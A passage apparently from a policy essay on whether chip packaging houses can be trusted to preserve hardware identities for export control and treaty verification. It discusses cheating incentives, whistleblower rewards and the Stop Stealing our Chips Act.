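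The size of *L* depends on who is cheating, because a few employees who sell good dies as scrap don't bear the company's loss. Whistleblower rewards could help, since a hidden production run needs several people to keep quiet. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export-control violations, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The House had not yet passed it then.

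A government could compensate a packaging house for lost business or order it to cooperate, and the fear of losing customers would then no longer deter it from tampering. Whether a government would do this depends on how much it would gain from a false chip identity. Smuggling is an easier way to get more computing power, and hacking is probably an easier way to read a rival's model weights. But if a treaty relied on signed workload reports, a false report would be valuable in itself, and a smuggled server could not supply one.

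The case for trusting the package is much stronger today for ordinary commerce than for verifying an agreement between rival states, as long as the designer keeps control of the keys and counts the scrap. Parties to such an agreement should plan on checking the packaging house from the start.
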